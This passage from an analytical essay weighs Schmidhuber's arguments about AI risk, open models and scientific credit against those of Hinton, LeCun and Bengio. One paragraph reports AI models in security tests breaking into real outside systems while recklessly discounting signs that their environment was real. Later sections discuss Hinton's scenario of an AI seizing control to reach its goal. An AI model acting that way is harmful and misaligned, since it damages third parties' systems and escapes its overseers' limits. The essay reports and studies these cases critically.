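Schmidhuber accepts that bad actors will use AI, but replies that others can use the same tools against them. He points to earlier weapons, from sticks and axes to gunpowder, rockets and drones, and says that whoever adopted a new one soon faced enemies who had it too. But having a weapon doesn't mean being able to stop it. Several countries have had hydrogen bombs for decades, and none has a reliable defence against a large attack. Their main protection is the threat of retaliation, which works poorly against an attacker who is anonymous or doesn't mind dying.

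Software security is a good place to test his claim, because attackers and defenders can use the same models to search for the same flaws. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded flaws had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which is better than many people feared, but with so many more flaws, the number exploited has still roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

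Security flaws are fixed more slowly than they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of flaws that the AI company Anthropic found with its models. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Defenders with enough staff can do far better. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Schmidhuber's claim therefore seems to hold best for rich organisations, and less well for everyone who depends on software that few people maintain.

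His argument also assumes there is a bad actor to fight. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Nobody involved wanted to attack those systems, so the remedy was better training and isolation. Giving the victims equally powerful AI would at most have limited the damage.

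### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Schmidhuber told 田 that AI did not currently pose new existential threats, and that people should be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs on rockets, which can destroy a big city within seconds without any AI. This still looks right about the present, since none of the incidents that Anthropic described was comparable to a nuclear attack.

The people who wanted a pause, however, were mostly worried about later systems. Someone in 1935 could have truthfully said that artillery was more dangerous than nuclear physics, but that would have been poor guidance for the next decade. Schmidhuber's reliance on current dangers is odd, since he expects machines far smarter than people and admits that nobody will be able to control them for long. A large nuclear risk also doesn't make the risk from AI smaller.

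### Open development and the dangerous recipe

NNAISENSE's motto is "AI∀", where ∀ is the logical symbol for "for all". Schmidhuber wants AI to be cheap and widely available, and he told 田 that the Saudi money behind his work at KAUST benefits the rest of the world because the university produces many open-source results. His own group, however, has released only some of its code. In his 2015 Reddit session, the most popular question was why the group did not post the code behind its competition wins. He called himself a big fan of open source and pointed to PyBrain, the group's public machine-learning library, but said that industrial projects made some of the code hard to release. He admitted that "we published less code than we could have".

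In 2023 he backed two open letters to the European Parliament, which was then working on the EU's AI Act. Both came from LAION, a group that builds open AI models and datasets. *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) argues that outsiders can audit open models for risks, that smaller firms can build on them instead of depending on a few large companies, and that organisations can adapt them without handing over sensitive data. It also asks for rules in proportion to risk and for public supercomputers where researchers could study open models under oversight. *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) goes further and urges the EU to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and David Ha, head of Sakana AI, also supported the second letter.

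The second letter compares open AI to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose many users find and repair its flaws quickly. The comparison is only partly apt, because nobody can yet read most of a large model's billions of parameters the way a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of Linux. Anyone can also download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall the copies if it later finds a dangerous ability. Openness does let independent researchers test a model without its maker's permission, which helps safety.

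Readers commenting on the 2011 questionnaire asked how far openness should go. One of them, jimrandomh, agreed that a published recipe for self-improving AI would lead to many AIs with goals hostile to humans. He was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. When someone put this to Schmidhuber on Reddit in 2015, he asked whether it would be better if "some single guy" had the recipe. He added that the biggest threat to humans will, as always, come from other humans.

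Concentrated power is a serious worry, because one person or company with the only superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. But there are many options between leaving the method for building it with one owner and publishing it to everyone online. Several governments could hold the method jointly, for example, or researchers could delay publication until defences were ready. Publication would not spread power evenly, since those with the most hardware could run the most copies. It would also bring about the situation Schmidhuber himself described in 2011, in which selection among competing AIs decides whose values last.

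He expects falling prices to solve the problem of unequal access to hardware. In an undated excerpt posted on a web forum, *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he uses his price trend to predict that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $5 billion in ten years, so "a few big AI utilities" won't control AI. At that rate, the same computing power would take 40 years to reach $5,000, a price many households could afford, although more efficient software could shorten the wait. One forum member replied that people had made similar promises about microcomputers, but corporations then regained power through the cloud. Large companies can also spend the same money on better machines, so cheaper hardware alone may not close the gap.

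For now, open models are keeping up better than that reply suggests. In late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the best public closed models, though the leading labs also had stronger unreleased models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. The progress of open models supports Schmidhuber's view that a few companies will struggle to keep AI to themselves. It also means that withholding a dangerous ability from a closed model may delay its spread only briefly, which gives defenders little time to work through a backlog of thousands of flaws.

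Moonshot tried to make its model safer before releasing the weights. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33%. Anyone who downloads the new version can train it further, including on the material that Moonshot took out.

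## His disputes with Hinton, LeCun and Bengio over credit and over risk

LeCun and Schmidhuber supported the same letter on open AI, but they have quarrelled for more than a decade over who invented what. Schmidhuber has a similar quarrel with Hinton and Bengio. Journalists often call LeCun, Hinton and Bengio the godfathers of AI for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Hinton and Bengio think AI could destroy humanity, but on this question LeCun sides with Schmidhuber in rejecting the warnings.

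### Who deserves the credit

In May 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun reviewed deep learning in the journal Nature. Within weeks Schmidhuber published a critique accusing them of citing each other heavily and neglecting the field's earlier pioneers. He named Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. He also named Seppo Linnainmaa, who in 1970 published the method behind backpropagation, an efficient way to work out how much each connection in a network contributes to an error.

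Hinton has partly conceded the point about backpropagation. He wrote on Reddit in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented it, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. He does claim credit for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular. That seems a fair way to divide the credit, though Schmidhuber would add that authors who learn of earlier work should acknowledge it from then on.

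The tone got worse in 2016, when LeCun told The New York Times that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had given no examples. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Schmidhuber objected that the award credited them with breakthroughs that others, including his group, had made first.

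Schmidhuber titled his response to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism*. Hinton had shared the prize with John Hopfield, known for a network that stores patterns and recalls them from fragments. Schmidhuber pointed out that Shun-ichi Amari had published a learning network of this kind in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. He also complained that Hinton's 1985 paper on the Boltzmann machine, a related network that learns internal representations, did not cite Ivakhnenko and Lapa. Amari's priority is well documented, but most readers take "plagiarism" to mean deliberate copying, which a missing citation doesn't prove.

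The latest dispute concerns the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022 and now develops at his company AMI Labs. A JEPA turns the current video frame and the next one into compact summaries and learns to predict the second summary from the first, rather than predicting every pixel of the next frame. Training has to prevent the model from making all summaries identical, which would make them perfectly predictable but useless.

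In *Who invented JEPA?*, a note from March 2026, Schmidhuber argues that JEPA is essentially predictability maximisation, which he and Daniel Prelinger introduced in 1992. In that method, two networks receive related inputs and learn descriptions that match each other while remaining as specific as possible. The two methods are similar, but the 1992 work acknowledges a related method by Suzanna Becker and Hinton and uses one of their test problems, so by Schmidhuber's own standard some of the credit should go to Hinton.

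LeCun replied with a joke, which Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces. He said he had written down f(x) = 0 in high school and that, because every theory is a special case of this equation, he had invented everything. He also said, more seriously, that ideas are easy to come up with and that showing how to make them work is what matters.

### Curiosity and adversarial networks

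The joke is unfair to Schmidhuber's better claims, which rest on much closer similarities. The best known concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and six colleagues introduced in 2014. For several years GANs produced the most realistic artificial images.

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, receives both real images x and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. Both networks train on a single quantity:

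V = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, maps GANs onto the first version of his curiosity method, which rewarded a controller for its world model's prediction errors. In his account, the generator is the controller, the discriminator is the world model, and each image is an action. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given set, here the real images, and 0 otherwise.

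Suppose the discriminator estimates a 30% chance that a fake image is real. Its error is −log(1 − 0.3), or 0.36. If the generator improves the fake until the estimate reaches 80%, the error rises to 1.61. The generator's gain equals the discriminator's loss, just as the curious controller of 1990 gained from its model's errors.

An important difference is the training data. A curious agent's model learns from the results of the agent's own experiments, but a GAN's discriminator must also train on real images that the generator did not make, which are represented by the first term of V. If it trained only on the generator's images, the correct output would practically always be 0. The discriminator would learn to output 0 every time, and the generator would learn nothing about real images.

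The two methods also have opposite aims. Curiosity succeeds when the model has learned to predict the world so well that the controller can no longer find anything it gets wrong, whereas a GAN succeeds when the fakes are so good that the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. Users then usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

So calling GANs a "special case" is mathematically defensible, provided that the world model may also learn from examples the controller did not produce. It doesn't follow that Schmidhuber had invented GANs in 1990, because someone still had to see that the game could be used to imitate a collection of images, and then make it work.

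Goodfellow and colleagues did answer Schmidhuber in their 2014 paper, but about another of his methods, predictability minimisation from 1991. In that method, one network encodes data while another tries to predict each part of the code from the rest, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The paper listed three differences:

- Competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, but just an additional pressure in the older method.
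- One GAN network feeds a whole image to the other, while the older method compares single numbers.
- A GAN is a minimax game, in which one side maximises what the other minimises, while the older method simply minimises an objective.

Schmidhuber rejects the last of these three differences in his 2019 paper, and he seems to be right, because his encoder maximises the error that the predictor minimises. The other two differences stand. Goodfellow later wrote that Schmidhuber, as a reviewer of the 2014 paper, had asked for GANs to be renamed "inverse PM", after predictability minimisation. None of this addresses the comparison with curiosity, which Schmidhuber set out in detail only in 2019.

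Outside commentators tend to credit Schmidhuber with early ideas without treating later work as mere copies. In notes on the history of the field, rajatkb calls predictability minimisation a precursor of GANs. In *Five Months in Munich*, the Substack writer akmaier wants to revisit Schmidhuber's 1991 work while still crediting the decades of effort that made such ideas work at scale. Akmaier also gives weight to an endorsement by David Ha, who is not neutral, since he has written papers with Schmidhuber and heads the company Schmidhuber now advises. These cases suggest that Schmidhuber is often right that an idea is older than its famous version, but less convincing when he treats the famous version as adding little.

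### Four views of the danger

On risk, the four men differ most over where an AI's goals will come from.

| | Will AI surpass humans? | Will it set its own goals? | Could it end humanity? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | Yes, within decades | Yes, and different AIs will have conflicting goals | Unlikely, as AIs will lose interest in people | Keep developing AI, and do it openly |
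| LeCun | Yes, but not through language models alone | No, people will set its goals and limits | He rejects the warnings | Build a different kind of AI, openly |
| Hinton | Yes, perhaps soon | It will derive subgoals from the goals people give it | Yes | Test models independently and regulate globally |
| Bengio | Yes | Today's designs can develop hidden goals, but others need not | Yes | Build AI that has no goals, and govern it well |

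Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton illustrated his worry with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, but even it might take control, because control helps it get things done. Like Hawking's flooded anthill, this example doesn't depend on malice, so Schmidhuber's lack-of-interest argument doesn't answer it.

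Hinton's probabilities are harder to pin down because they refer to different events. In an earlier interview, reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take control, and called this a "wild guess". In October 2026, Constantin reported that Hinton gave the same range for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years did not seem unreasonable and that it would be foolish to say only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Benčić (2026), in *Čuveni nobelovac*, still cited the 10% figure on 18 October.

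Three days later, an El País headline quoted Hinton as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us", with no time frame (Alpañés, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*). A low chance of extinction could be consistent with a high chance of a takeover, since an AI could take control without killing everyone. If a takeover had a 15% chance and one in fifteen takeovers led to extinction, the chance of extinction that way would be 1%. But extinction within ten years can't be more likely than extinction at any time, so the 1% conflicts with the Newsnight figure unless Hinton meant something narrower by it. He said on Newsnight that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

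His case for caution doesn't depend on a precise probability. He told the Guardian in October that you wouldn't board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and most people would refuse at 1% too. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as regulators test medicines. He and Bengio were also among the 400 scientists who signed an October letter to call for international standards for containing AI models that can hack, and for a record of containment failures.

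On 20 October, Hinton urged developers to give AI a lasting concern for people, but questioned whether it would survive in systems that rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. In theory, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine should preserve a concern for people written into its utility function, because it would evaluate any new utility function by the old one. But nobody knows how to write such a concern as a formula, and unlike the Gödel machine, today's self-improving systems don't rely on proofs.

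Bengio hopes to avoid the problem by building AI without goals. At LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, he is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which would give truthful answers based on probabilistic reasoning without trying to please or persuade anyone. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that this work had raised his optimism "by a big margin" by January 2026. Three years earlier he had felt desperate. He is now very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, though this does not mean that companies will build it. He still fears that someone could misuse even a safe method.

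Schmidhuber's artificial scientist is almost the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI, because it needs a controller to choose experiments, while Bengio wants something like the world model alone. Removing the controller eliminates the most obvious source of unwanted actions, but also the experiments from which Schmidhuber's agent learns. Companies would be tempted to put the controller back, because agents that act are more profitable. Bengio said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025 that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". He suggests using Scientist AI to oversee such agents, which could help if its judgements were reliable enough and companies let it block the agents' actions.

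### Two incompatible reasons not to worry

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he thinks current methods won't get there. Goltsev (2026), in *Yann LeCun's JEPA and World Models*, reports that LeCun calls language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, even though they have disproved conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That position becomes harder to defend as such results accumulate. It also gives limited reassurance about risk, because a system could be dangerous without understanding the world as a person does.

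LeCun's more durable argument, made in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and doesn't come with intelligence, so engineers can build machines without it. He now proposes machines that would pursue objectives set by people, within built-in limits. Hinton would reply that a machine with no desire for power could still seek control to achieve its objective. LeCun therefore has to show that the limits would hold against a system clever enough to find gaps in them.

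Schmidhuber, by contrast, expects AIs to pursue goals of their own, mostly away from Earth. He thinks built-in limits will not hold for every AI, because users will give their copies whatever goals they like. If LeCun is right, people will keep control and there is no reason to expect an independent machine civilisation to leave Earth.

Either story could still be true, and either might be enough to keep people alive. But they largely exclude each other, so nobody can be highly confident in both. Someone who gave each a 40% chance would have 20% left for neither being true. That two famous researchers reject the warnings is therefore weaker evidence against them than it looks, because each researcher would have to think the other's main reason is wrong.

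### Whether the credit dispute bears on risk

Rivalry over credit probably doesn't explain the four men's views on risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize, and Schmidhuber attacks all three, but they disagree with each other about risk. LeCun mocks Schmidhuber yet shares a conclusion with him on the subject.

Suspicions about motive do little more to settle the dispute. Schmidhuber has wanted to build a superhuman AI since he was a teenager, so he has a reason to believe that it will turn out well. Bengio told Goldman that he had avoided such thoughts about his own research until he began to worry about his children's future. But LawZero receives money from funders concerned with existential risk, so a sceptic could question his motives too. Hinton says he partly regrets his life's work, which suggests he is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

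If all of Schmidhuber's priority claims were correct, that would be a good reason to listen to him about what learning machines will be able to do, but he could still be wrong about how they will treat people. GANs showed that two competing networks can produce convincing pictures, which has no bearing on whether a curious superintelligence would leave humans alone. Hinton's argument about subgoals would be just as strong if the Nobel committee had given his prize to Amari.
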